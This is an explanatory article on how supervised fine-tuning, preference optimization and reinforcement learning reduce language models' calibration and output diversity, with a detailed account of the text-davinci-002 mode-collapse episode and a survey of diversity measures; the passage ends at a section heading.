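# Which training stage makes a language model stop behaving like a predictor: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization or reinforcement learning

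## What a base model predicts, and the stages of training that follow

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, and this pretraining yields a base model. They then put the base model through several further stages of training, known together as post-training, to make an assistant that answers requests or a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. A base model asked the same question ten times gives varied answers, while an assistant tends to give much the same answer each time. The assistant's probabilities are also often a poorer guide to how often it is right. Something in post-training causes these changes, and researchers have tried to find out which stage is responsible.

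### Next-token prediction and the log loss

Given "The capital of France is", a base model might put most of its probability on "Paris" and spread the rest over "a", "located" and thousands of other tokens. To generate text, software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge at any draw and produce quite different texts. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, so researchers often use it to study the model's own distribution.

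In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program computes the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero if that probability is near 1 and large if it is near 0. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

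Suppose that a certain kind of question in the training text continues with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, with nothing in the context to show which it will be. If the model puts probability *q* on "yes", its expected loss is

−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.8 this comes to 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.50. At *q* = 0.99 it comes to 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605, or about 0.93. The overconfident model's loss is 0.21 lower on each "yes" but 3.0 higher on each "no", and "yes" is only four times as common. Its average loss is even higher than the 0.69 of a model that splits its probability evenly. Setting the derivative to zero gives *q* = 0.8 exactly, and the same algebra holds for any other frequency. The loss of 0.50 at *q* = 0.8 is the entropy of the text, its average surprise, which no training can remove. The additional 0.43 at *q* = 0.99 is the KL divergence,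 which measures how far the model's distribution departs from the text's and which training works to reduce.

Other ways of scoring would not have this effect. If the model earned one point per correct guess, always guessing "yes" would earn 0.8 points on average, while guessing "yes" 80% of the time would earn only 0.68.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers. If a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time on the questions where the model gives it a 70% probability, shifting some probability off the top answer in those cases would lower the loss. The paper proves that a model's confidence matches its accuracy perfectly if and only if no correction of this type can lower its loss. It is an assumption, though a plausible one, that pretraining finds every such correction that is easy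 to learn. The paper's more than 650 experiments mostly support this assumption. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including small ones, but confidence no longer matched accuracy when base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems before answering.

### The predictor properties

A model whose probabilities match its training text has several properties that an assistant may lack. Its outputs vary in the same proportions as the text, so if "yes" follows a prompt 80% of the time, the model outputs "yes" in about eight runs out of ten. It is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right, at least where the training text was right. It predicts new text accurately, as measured by log loss on text outside the training set. It can also continue text by many kinds of writer. A model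 that continued a legal brief and a teenager's forum post in the same voice would predict both less accurately, so training to reduce the loss teaches it to infer from the context who is writing.

Variety alone is a poor sign of good prediction. The model in the example above that splits its probability evenly is more varied than the text and has a higher loss. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with its finished assistant. On 200 questions, with ten samples for each at temperature 1, the base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the assistant's into 3.58. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, against 1% for the base model. The difference is large, but answers were grouped by shared word pairs, so two phrasings of one answer could count as two groups. The results show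 that the assistant repeats itself, but not how much of the lost variety was worth having.

Psychologists and social scientists who use language models as stand-ins for human participants want them to behave like predictors, because a stand-in should make people's errors as often as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants and measured models' log loss on each participant's responses. Across three model families, base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap was modest, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. Post-trained models also identified people's most common response less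 often than base models did, so the gap cannot be explained only by post-trained models assigning too much probability to that response.

Base models have an advantage only on some questions. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models reproduce the spread of human answers, compares 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The tuned models did better, by up to 40 points, on questions where people agree, and worse on those where opinion was most divided.

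Another use is sampling many attempts at a problem. If a program can check the solutions, one success in a hundred tries is enough, and it helps if the tries differ. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025) as finding that base models overtake models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers once the number of attempts is large. Writing stories and searching for prompts that make another model misbehave also require varied outputs. Forecasting depends more on calibration. An insurer who prices a risk at 20% loses money if the event happens 40% of the time.

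### Why developers do not stop at the base model

A model that accurately predicts human text also reproduces human mistakes, which is a problem in an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognize common mistakes but write code like the rare good programmers in its training data. On this view, post-training selects from what the base model can already do, and some narrowing is intended.

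Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the output of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) measures the tradeoff between diversity and quality for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. On open-ended requests, the base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse as the assistant version's, while the assistant version's scored 5.95 times as high on quality.

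### The stages in their usual order

InstructGPT set the pattern for training later models. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 further on the results, using some 13,000 prompts. In this stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the example answers under the same log loss as in pretraining. The resulting model responds to a request instead of continuing it as if it were a web page.

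Preference optimization comes next and uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the model from departing too far from a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint (the weights saved after supervised fine-tuning). Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model's responses close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and guards against mode collapse, in which the model concentrates probability on a few high-scoring answers.

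Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. For each pair of responses, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model. The language model doesn't have to generate text during training, so DPO takes much less compute.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem and earns a reward if its final answer matches the known one.

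Most companies publish only the finished assistant, sometimes with the base model. An exception is the recipe that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published at the Allen Institute for AI, together with the data, the code and a checkpoint for every stage. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three sizes. For the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, the stages looked like this:

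| Stage | What goes in | What training raises | Average benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts, each with a response | Probability of the given response | 60.6 |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs of responses | Probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one | 64.7 |
| RLVR | 29,946 prompts with an automatic check | Share of the model's own answers that pass | 65.1 |

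People wrote some of the SFT responses, but many came from strong assistants, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the Llama model learned to imitate models that had already been through post-training. For the preference pairs, Lambert and colleagues typically drew four responses to a prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one, with no human comparison. The RLVR prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, and instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs.

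The benchmark scores measure usefulness and give little evidence of whether the model still behaves like a predictor, but they do show how unequal the stages' effects were. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 12.4 after SFT to 33.5 after DPO, and RLVR added one point. Lambert and colleagues also took the final model from a checkpoint before the end of the RLVR run, which they picked for its scores on mathematics and instruction-following. Tülu 3 is therefore a weak guide to the effect on a model's distribution of the much longer reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

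### Locating a loss and explaining it

With a checkpoint for each stage, a researcher can measure a property four times and find which two checkpoints it drops between. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant, as *The Alignment Tax* does, shows the combined effect of all the stages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that little was known about the effect of each stage. In 2025, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* still attributed slow progress to the lack of open models with a checkpoint at every stage, and named OLMo, the Allen Institute's family of models, as a notable exception.

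Finding the interval in which a model changes doesn't establish why it changes. The cause may be the objective, since perhaps any training that rewards high scores concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. But the data also changes at each stage. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four OLMo 2 checkpoints on how closely their answers matched human survey responses. Post-training improved the match on the World Values Survey but worsened it on two other sets of questions unless the researchers corrected the models' probabilities. The suggested reason is that the training data happened to suit some of the surveyed populations better than others. This is a guess, but a change of objective alone would hardly explain opposite results from the same checkpoints. Binz and colleagues provide stronger evidence that further training does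 not in itself make a model a worse predictor. Their model Centaur, a language model further trained on records of human behavior, predicted people better than its starting model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks outside its training set.

How much a training stage appears to change a model can also depend on what came before it. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on grade-school mathematics from an SFT checkpoint and from a DPO checkpoint, with the same data and the same penalty. Both runs reached the same level of reward, but the model trained from the SFT checkpoint moved further from its starting point.

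Even the base model is not always a clean baseline. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately mixed instruction data and worked-out reasoning into the later part of base training, so that training may already have made some of the changes SFT would otherwise make. They also released models trained with RLVR directly from the base model, which lets others study RLVR without SFT or DPO before it. Researchers had no such models in 2022, when the best-known early diagnosis blamed RLHF for a collapse in a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

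## The text-davinci-002 episode: a collapse blamed on RLHF in a model not trained with it

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), calls RLHF the "core technique" behind them. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates the change with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures of what they saw.

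In a footnote, OpenAI said that the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback but by a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe in a later publication. Few readers seem to have noticed the footnote, and for most of 2022 people discussed the API models as products of RLHF.

### Near-identical answers and a favorite number

The best-known study of such a model is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post that the AI safety company Conjecture published in November 2022. Its title originally ended with "due to RLHF". In the post, the pseudonymous researcher janus compared text-davinci-002, one of the instruction-following models on the API, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. The API showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, so janus could inspect the distribution as well as sample from it.

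Given the prompt "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied in much the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer and it is up to the individual to decide. The model often put more than 99% of its probability on a single token. It gave almost exactly the same reply to "Are AIs real?" Davinci's continuations of "Are bugs real?" varied widely.

Janus first suspected the training data. If the examples included many tactful answers to controversial questions, the model might have learned to treat any odd question of this form as controversial. A commenter on the post later suggested, similarly, that the stock reply suits "Are ghosts real?" and that the model may have applied it too broadly. The model still treated bananas, mammals and cows as plainly real, however.

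Janus began to doubt the data explanation after trying to write fiction with the model. The prompt was the opening of a greentext, a type of story from the forum 4chan told in short lines that each begin with ">". Its narrator is a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, believed was sentient. In sample after sample, the narrator soon left and the story ended. When janus restarted the generation from a later line, the endings were still nearly the same, except that the Google employee in the story was now usually "disappointed" or "relieved", and once "crestfallen". OpenAI's contractors are unlikely to have written or rated many stories like this. Janus concluded that the collapse had spread to kinds of text that the later training had never covered.

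Requests for a random number made the difference easier to measure. Asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, giving slightly more to 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. People also have favorite numbers, and an accurate model of human text would reproduce them, so this result alone doesn't prove that text-davinci-002 was the worse predictor. Janus therefore wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. With these prompts, text-davinci-002 favored the highest number. In a commenter's version with a six-sided die, it gave 6 a probability of more than 73%.

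For a fair die, a forecast of one-sixth for each number has an average log loss of ln 6, or 1.79. A forecast of 73% on 6, with the rest spread evenly over the other five numbers, has a loss of

−(1/6) ln 0.73 − (5/6) ln 0.054,

which is about 2.48. Any other way of distributing the remaining 27% would make it higher. As a prediction of dice this is very poor, and a base model trained on accurate reports of dice would learn to avoid it.

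For the range from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. Slightly rewording the prompt rarely changed which number was most likely, but an entirely different prompt often did. Both text-davinci-002 and the base model, davinci, favored 42, but their rankings of the numbers otherwise seemed unrelated, so the later training had done more than exaggerate the base model's existing biases.

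When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 gave a relatively flat distribution over the numbers, flatter even than davinci's. The same code inside a chat conversation worked much less well. Text-davinci-002 could therefore still produce a nearly even distribution, depending on what kind of document the prompt resembled. Janus found that questions and instructions, the formats most common in the later training, were generally very likely to trigger collapse. Including a few examples that differed sharply from one another could sometimes prevent it.

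### Why a higher temperature did not help

Some people suggested to janus that post-training had only lowered the model's effective temperature, so raising the temperature setting would restore the variety. Janus tried this on the bugs question. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the model kept to the stock reply at first, but the text soon turned into word salad.

Raising the temperature can't restore the base model's distribution, because the temperature setting contains no information about which unlikely tokens are sensible. Software applies a temperature *T* by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a model puts 99% on one token, 0.9% on a sensible alternative, and one in a billion on each of 50,000 nonsensical tokens. At a temperature of 1.4, the top token still gets about 95% and the alternative gets 3%.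 At 1.9, the top token gets 50%, the alternative only 4%, and the nonsensical tokens a combined 46% because there are so many of them.

Janus also edited the stock reply partway through and let the model continue from the altered text. One edit inserted the claim that people believe in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model still ended the reply with exactly the same sentence about how it is up to the individual to decide. After several more edits, the model wrote that bugs are probably real, but it was just as confident in each token as before. Janus called these recurring end points attractors and found none like them in davinci, even at low temperatures.

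A commenter suggested that fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to stick with the answer it would give at temperature 0, where software always picks the most likely token. That answer is usually the most reasonable one, and a general habit of boosting the most likely tokens would carry over to unfamiliar prompts such as the greentext without any deeper change. The commenter agreed that users could not undo the effect by raising the temperature. The two accounts differ on how much the model had changed internally, and janus's tests could not settle this because they measured only outputs. The random numbers fit janus's account better, since the model favored different numbers from davinci instead of favoring the same ones more strongly.

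### How often the stock answer came up

The post made the model's replies look more uniform than they were. A commenter found that, given the bare prompt "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 began its reply with "Yes" 38% of the time, "There" 36% and "Bugs" 12%. "There" usually opened the stock reply. Another reader got the same result and said the post had led them to expect something like 90%. At temperature 0, the model just answered that bugs are real. When the prompt asked for a clear and concise answer, over 95% of replies were straightforward.

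This correction changes the model's reputation more than it changes the estimate of its entropy. After the first word, the rest of the reply was nearly fixed. "Yes" usually led to "Yes, bugs are real", and "Bugs" always led to "Bugs are real". Janus's examples suggested that the model had one stock reply. It had a handful, but even the commenter who found the 36% agreed that its entropy was extremely low.

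The same commenter objected more fundamentally to treating low entropy as a defect. Suppose a user asks whether something is true, and the model puts the probability at 80%. A base model would say "yes" in eight runs out of ten, while a good assistant would say "probably" in all ten. The assistant's replies don't vary, but each one tells the user more than "yes" or "no" would. On this view, the developers wanted an assistant that gives its best answer and had no reason to want one that samples from what somebody might have said. People who used base models for practical work often turned the temperature down for the same reason.

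This is a good defense of repetition where one answer is best. It applies to the bugs question, where "there is no one answer" is a silly reply even if the model gives it only once. It doesn't apply to the die, because no single number is the best answer and a person who asks for a fair roll wants the numbers to come up equally often. It also doesn't apply to requests for several story ideas to choose from, and the commenter named choosing a favorite from several outputs as a case where variety is useful. The random numbers and the fiction are therefore the main evidence that text-davinci-002 had lost something its users might want.

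### The correction, and what FeedME was

Soon after the post appeared, several credible sources told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus shortened the title, put a correction at the top, and published a notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which quotes OpenAI's footnote. Janus left the rest of the post unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF".

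The mistake was easy to make because Ouyang and colleagues had used the name InstructGPT for models trained with RLHF, and OpenAI's documentation then listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. Anyone who read both would conclude that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, unless they had also read the footnote. Janus had talked for months with dozens of people about odd behavior "due to RLHF" and took their lack of objection as confirmation.

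The model's behavior also seemed to confirm the RLHF label. As janus explains in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a model trained to predict text should be calibrated, so extreme confidence in one arbitrary outcome seemed to come from a different objective, and reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy. But log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in whatever text it is currently training on. If nine out of ten examples in a fine-tuning set answer a type of question with the same phrase, a model that puts 90% on that phrase is well calibrated for that set, even though it looks overconfident when compared with text from the internet.

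By the end of November 2022, OpenAI had published a fuller account in its model index for researchers. The company had trained text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models with a method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI also described it as distilling the best completions from all of its models. FeedME used no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

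Text-davinci-003, which came out on November 28, was an RLHF model. According to *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article by Scale, which supplied the human feedback, OpenAI trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in the InstructGPT paper.

People were still arguing in 2025 about whether OpenAI had lied. Critics said the company had let nearly everyone believe for ten months that its API models were the ones in the paper. Others answered that the documentation was accurate if read very carefully, though they conceded that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear up the confusion. The footnote is evidence against an outright lie, but it disclosed only that the models differed, not that the API models had been trained without reinforcement learning.

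### Comparing the base, supervised and RLHF models

The release of text-davinci-003 made a better test possible. In 2023, researchers at Conjecture gave the same prompts to a base model, the FeedME model and the RLHF model, and compared the probabilities each assigned to the numbers from 0 to 100. They reused two of janus's prompts, a plain request for a random integer and a longer conversation with an AI assistant. They added two that looked nothing like a request to an assistant, one imitating a Python session and one a command line.

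The Conjecture researchers' first draft used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 belonged to a newer series, GPT-3.5, whose base was code-davinci-002, so the researchers added the correct base model and revised their post. OpenAI had not made the name GPT-3.5 public before its model index appeared, and for most of 2022 outsiders didn't know that text-davinci-002 had a different base from GPT-3. Janus had guessed this in a footnote, and had noticed that the random numbers from code-davinci-002 usually resembled davinci's.

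| Model | Training | When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model, GPT-3 | Fairly even, with a slight preference for 42 |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model, GPT-3.5 | Usually much like davinci |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 with FeedME | Strong preference for 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 with RLHF | No collapse onto 97 |

Text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not have the symptom that janus had attributed to RLHF. A commenter on the original post had also tried the request on this model and found its numbers much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. The researchers saw no pattern of higher entropy in the base model across the four prompts. They concluded that FeedME seemed to have caused a collapse on janus's two prompts, but that the finding was not robust.

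Correcting the base model weakened one of the researchers' results. In the first draft, the supposed base model, davinci, had by far the lowest entropy of the three models on one prompt. Once code-davinci-002 replaced it, the base model no longer had by far the lowest entropy on any prompt. When asked for a number "uniformly at random", code-davinci-002 still had the lowest entropy, but text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer with a number from the range, so the comparison means little. The entropies were also uncertain because the API did not return probabilities for every token, and the researchers could only bound the rest.

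They also tried the greentext on davinci, using an opening that did not mention leaving. Somebody left in six of ten samples, usually the narrator, and three of the other four repeated endlessly. This suggests that the ending was less peculiar to text-davinci-002 than janus had thought. The evidence is weak because the researchers set the temperature to 0.3, which narrows any model's output, and because davinci was not the base model for text-davinci-002.

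A comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. OpenAI said it trained its models on the best data available at the time, so the two could differ in data as well as in method. Text-davinci-003 probably went through supervised fine-tuning before PPO, and possibly through FeedME as well. In one test, the two models were not performing the same task. When prompted to report a die roll, text-davinci-003 put almost no probability on the numbers 1 to 6 and a good deal on "X" and on blanks to fill in.

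A more serious objection came from a commenter who had spent hours generating poems with both models. The commenter found davinci the most varied, text-davinci-002 next and text-davinci-003 the least. The random numbers had suggested the opposite order for the last two. Text-davinci-003 returned to greeting-card sentiment whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topics and even verse forms. Next-token entropy can miss this difference, because a model may have many ways to word each line and still write the same poem every time. Similarly, an over-trained OpenAI model could vary its wording while steering every story to a wedding party.

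The researcher who replied accepted that sameness was hard to measure. They had tried turning whole completions into embeddings, lists of numbers meant to place texts with similar meanings close together, but gave up because the distances were large even between completions that looked alike. So the comparison showed that text-davinci-003 did not collapse on a few requests for a number, but not whether it wrote more varied prose or verse than text-davinci-002.

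In Scale's tests, text-davinci-003 wrote rhyming verse when asked, while text-davinci-002 mostly failed to. Some of the variety in text-davinci-002's poems may therefore have come from its failure to follow instructions. That failure can't explain the commenter's complaint that text-davinci-003 kept rhyming when told not to.

In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) later compared 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models: davinci-instruct-beta (an early model with instruction tuning but no RLHF), text-davinci-003, and gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind the free version of ChatGPT). The prompts varied the requested author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the type of story. Hamilton then used software to group the stories by shared vocabulary. Gpt-3.5-turbo's stories fell into recognizable groups whichever author the prompt had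 requested, and names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred. For both older models, the software found no coherent topic in most of the stories.

By this measure, RLHF had not made text-davinci-003 conspicuously repetitive, and some change between it and gpt-3.5-turbo had a larger effect. Hamilton blames too much alignment training in general but does not test which part was responsible. The study also left out text-davinci-002 and both base models, so it can't settle the disagreement about the poems.

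### What the correction proves

The episode shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning in its own training, so any theory that only the pursuit of reward can cause collapse is wrong. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on a fixed set of examples with the log loss, as in pretraining, yet the model strongly favored 97 when asked for a random number, and its simulated die rolls were biased.

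Janus had thought text-davinci-002 resembled a goal-directed agent more than a predictor. One commenter suggested more simply that it was still a predictor, but of text from a slightly different world, where people hedge constantly and awkward conversations end quickly. This explanation fits a supervised model well. It would also explain why the model returned to its usual ending after someone edited the middle of a reply, since that ending is common in such a world. The commenter admitted that the random numbers were the hardest part to explain this way, because no plausible set of examples contains fair dice that land on 6 three times out of four.

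Human preferences may still have contributed to the collapse, even though text-davinci-002 wasn't trained with RLHF. FeedME used no reward model, but it trained the model on the samples people rated highest, which moves a model toward whatever raters like. Ratings can also narrow the output without anyone intending it. A labeler who sees the reply "97" to a request for a random number can't tell whether the model picks evenly among numbers or always answers 97, so 97 can get full marks every time. RLHF has the same weakness when its reward model scores one response at a time. The collapse in text-davinci-002 therefore can't be blamed on reinforcement learning, but we don't know how much preference judgements contributed.

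This doesn't clear RLHF altogether either, because text-davinci-002 could have inherited the collapse from the models that wrote its training samples. Someone asked Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, which models had written the top-rated samples. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, he answered, "A mix of previously trained models," and added that there were probably very few samples from base models, if any. The earlier models might have been RLHF models, models tuned only on human demonstrations, or earlier products of FeedME. OpenAI had trained RLHF models by January 2022, since its paper is about them, but it has not made public whether their samples went into text-davinci-002, or in what proportion.

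If RLHF models with the same habits wrote many of the samples used to fine-tune text-davinci-002, supervised fine-tuning only copied a collapse that reinforcement learning had produced. One commenter thought this likely but said that only an experiment could confirm it. In RLHF the model writes the responses it learns from, so a habit that scores well becomes more common in the next round and can reinforce itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples.

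The Conjecture researchers drew the opposite conclusion from text-davinci-003. It was trained with RLHF and did not collapse on 97, so they thought the problem probably came from some part of text-davinci-002's training other than samples from RLHF models. They also pointed out that RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from its reference model, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not do. But text-davinci-003 came out months after text-davinci-002, so it is poor evidence about the older models that wrote the samples. A preference for 97 could have been present in one RLHF model and absent from the next. It could also have come from the demonstrations or from chance in a single training run. Nobody outside OpenAI could train text-davinci-002 again to check whether chance was the cause.

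Deciding between these explanations would require training several copies of one base model, some on samples from base models and some on samples from RLHF models, with and without selection by rating. If the collapse appeared only with samples from RLHF models, it would be inherited from those models. If it appeared with top-rated samples from a base model but not with unselected ones, selection by rating would be the cause. A commenter recommended a similar experiment on known data, because there was no way to find out what OpenAI's models had been trained on.

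Even janus's original tests can no longer be repeated, because OpenAI began removing access to code-davinci-002 in 2023 and withdrew davinci and all three text-davinci models on January 4, 2024. Shortly before the January withdrawal, Hamilton advised researchers to move to models with openly released weights, which a company can't take back.

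## Measuring the loss and isolating one stage's share

Text-davinci-003 seemed more varied than text-davinci-002 in its random numbers but less varied in its poems. Both observations can be right, because no single number fully describes how varied a model's output is. Estimates of how much variety a training stage removed can therefore depend on the measure used.

### Entropy and the branching factor

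Some measures use the model's probabilities directly. If a model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy of its next-token distribution is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a prompt asks for a pet, and a base model assigns a probability of 50% to "dog", 25% to "cat" and 12.5% each to "parrot" and "goldfish". The entropy is 1.21 nats. Its exponential, the effective number of tokens, is easier to interpret. Here it is 3.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.4 tokens. If post-training raises "dog" to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats and the effective number of tokens to 1.2.

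Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply the same idea to a whole response. If H(Y | x) is the total entropy of a response Y of N tokens to a prompt x, the branching factor is

B = exp(H(Y | x) / N).

The branching factor is the effective number of tokens the model samples from at an average step. A two-token response with two equally likely tokens at each step has a branching factor of 2. So does a two-token response with four equally likely first tokens, each followed by a fixed second token. The branching factor therefore doesn't show where in a response the choices occur. It also doesn't show whether they matter. Splitting probability between "big" and "large" raises it, even if the response then continues in the same way and a reader would hardly notice the difference.

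### Comparing sampled responses

Other measures need only the text of the responses. Suppose that two models each answer the request for a pet four times:

- Model A: "I suggest a dog", "I suggest a cat", "I suggest a parrot", "I suggest a goldfish".
- Model B: "I suggest a dog", "Dogs make great pets", "Consider adopting a puppy", "Try getting a dog".

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) divided by the total number. It tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, U, by the number expected from random draws:

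EAD = U / (V(1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)),

where C is the total number of n-grams and V the size of the vocabulary.

To compare meanings, researchers run each response through an embedding model to get its embedding, *e*ᵢ. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, average the distance over all pairs of responses to a prompt:

D = average of (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)).

The Vendi score converts such similarities into an effective number of different responses. For *n* responses, let K be the matrix of pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of K/*n*. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), which is 1 if all the responses are identical and *n* if every pair has zero similarity.

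Suppose the embedding model gives every pair of model A's responses a similarity of 0.5 and every pair of model B's a similarity of 0.9. The measures then disagree about which model is more varied:

| Measure | Model A: four pets, one wording | Model B: one pet, four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 7/16 = 0.44 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| Distinct-2 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.5 | 0.1 |
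| Vendi score | 2.9 | 1.4 |

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how well several measures handle this problem with human writing. Crowd workers had written five different continuations of a text, then picked one and paraphrased it five times. In one collection, distinct-n with the best possible cutoff told sets of different continuations from sets of paraphrases with 68% to 77% accuracy, compared with 79% to 90% for sentence embeddings. In another, where word overlap hardly differed between the two kinds of set, distinct-n was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while embeddings were right 76% to 85% of the time. However, these were short texts by people, and embeddings had worked poorly on the text-davinci completions.

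Natural language inference (NLI) software classifies one statement as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither. A simple NLI diversity score assigns each pair of responses +1 for a contradiction, −1 for an entailment and 0 otherwise, then averages over all pairs. The score distinguishes "Bugs are real" from "Bugs are not real", which embeddings may place close together. It is less useful for fiction, since two unrelated plots neither entail nor contradict each other.

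For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k,

averaged over the problems. Researchers who sample *n* attempts and find *c* correct ones estimate it as one minus the fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any *k*. A model that solves every problem one time in ten scores 10% at *k* = 1 and almost 100% at *k* = 100. Pass@k ignores variety among wrong answers, but it also gives no credit for finding several correct methods.

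Measured diversity also depends on whether researchers compare responses to the same prompt or to different prompts. If a model has one fitting reply for each of a hundred questions, its responses vary widely across prompts but not at all on any one prompt. A model that answers every question with one of the same ten evasions varies somewhat on each prompt but repeats itself across prompts. The stock reply to "Are bugs real?" was a failure on one prompt, while the greeting-card sentiment in text-davinci-003's poems was a failure across prompts.

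The same measure can show a loss of diversity on some prompts and a gain on others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports per-prompt EAD on eight sets of prompts. For Olmo 3, the SFT checkpoint of the ordinary assistant scored lower than the base model on seven sets but higher on Alpaca, a set of general requests (0.78 for the SFT checkpoint, 0.68 for the base model). The base model could have scored lower on Alpaca because it got stuck repeating phrases, in which case the SFT checkpoint's higher score would reflect better writing more than a wider choice of answers.

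### How much narrower chat models are

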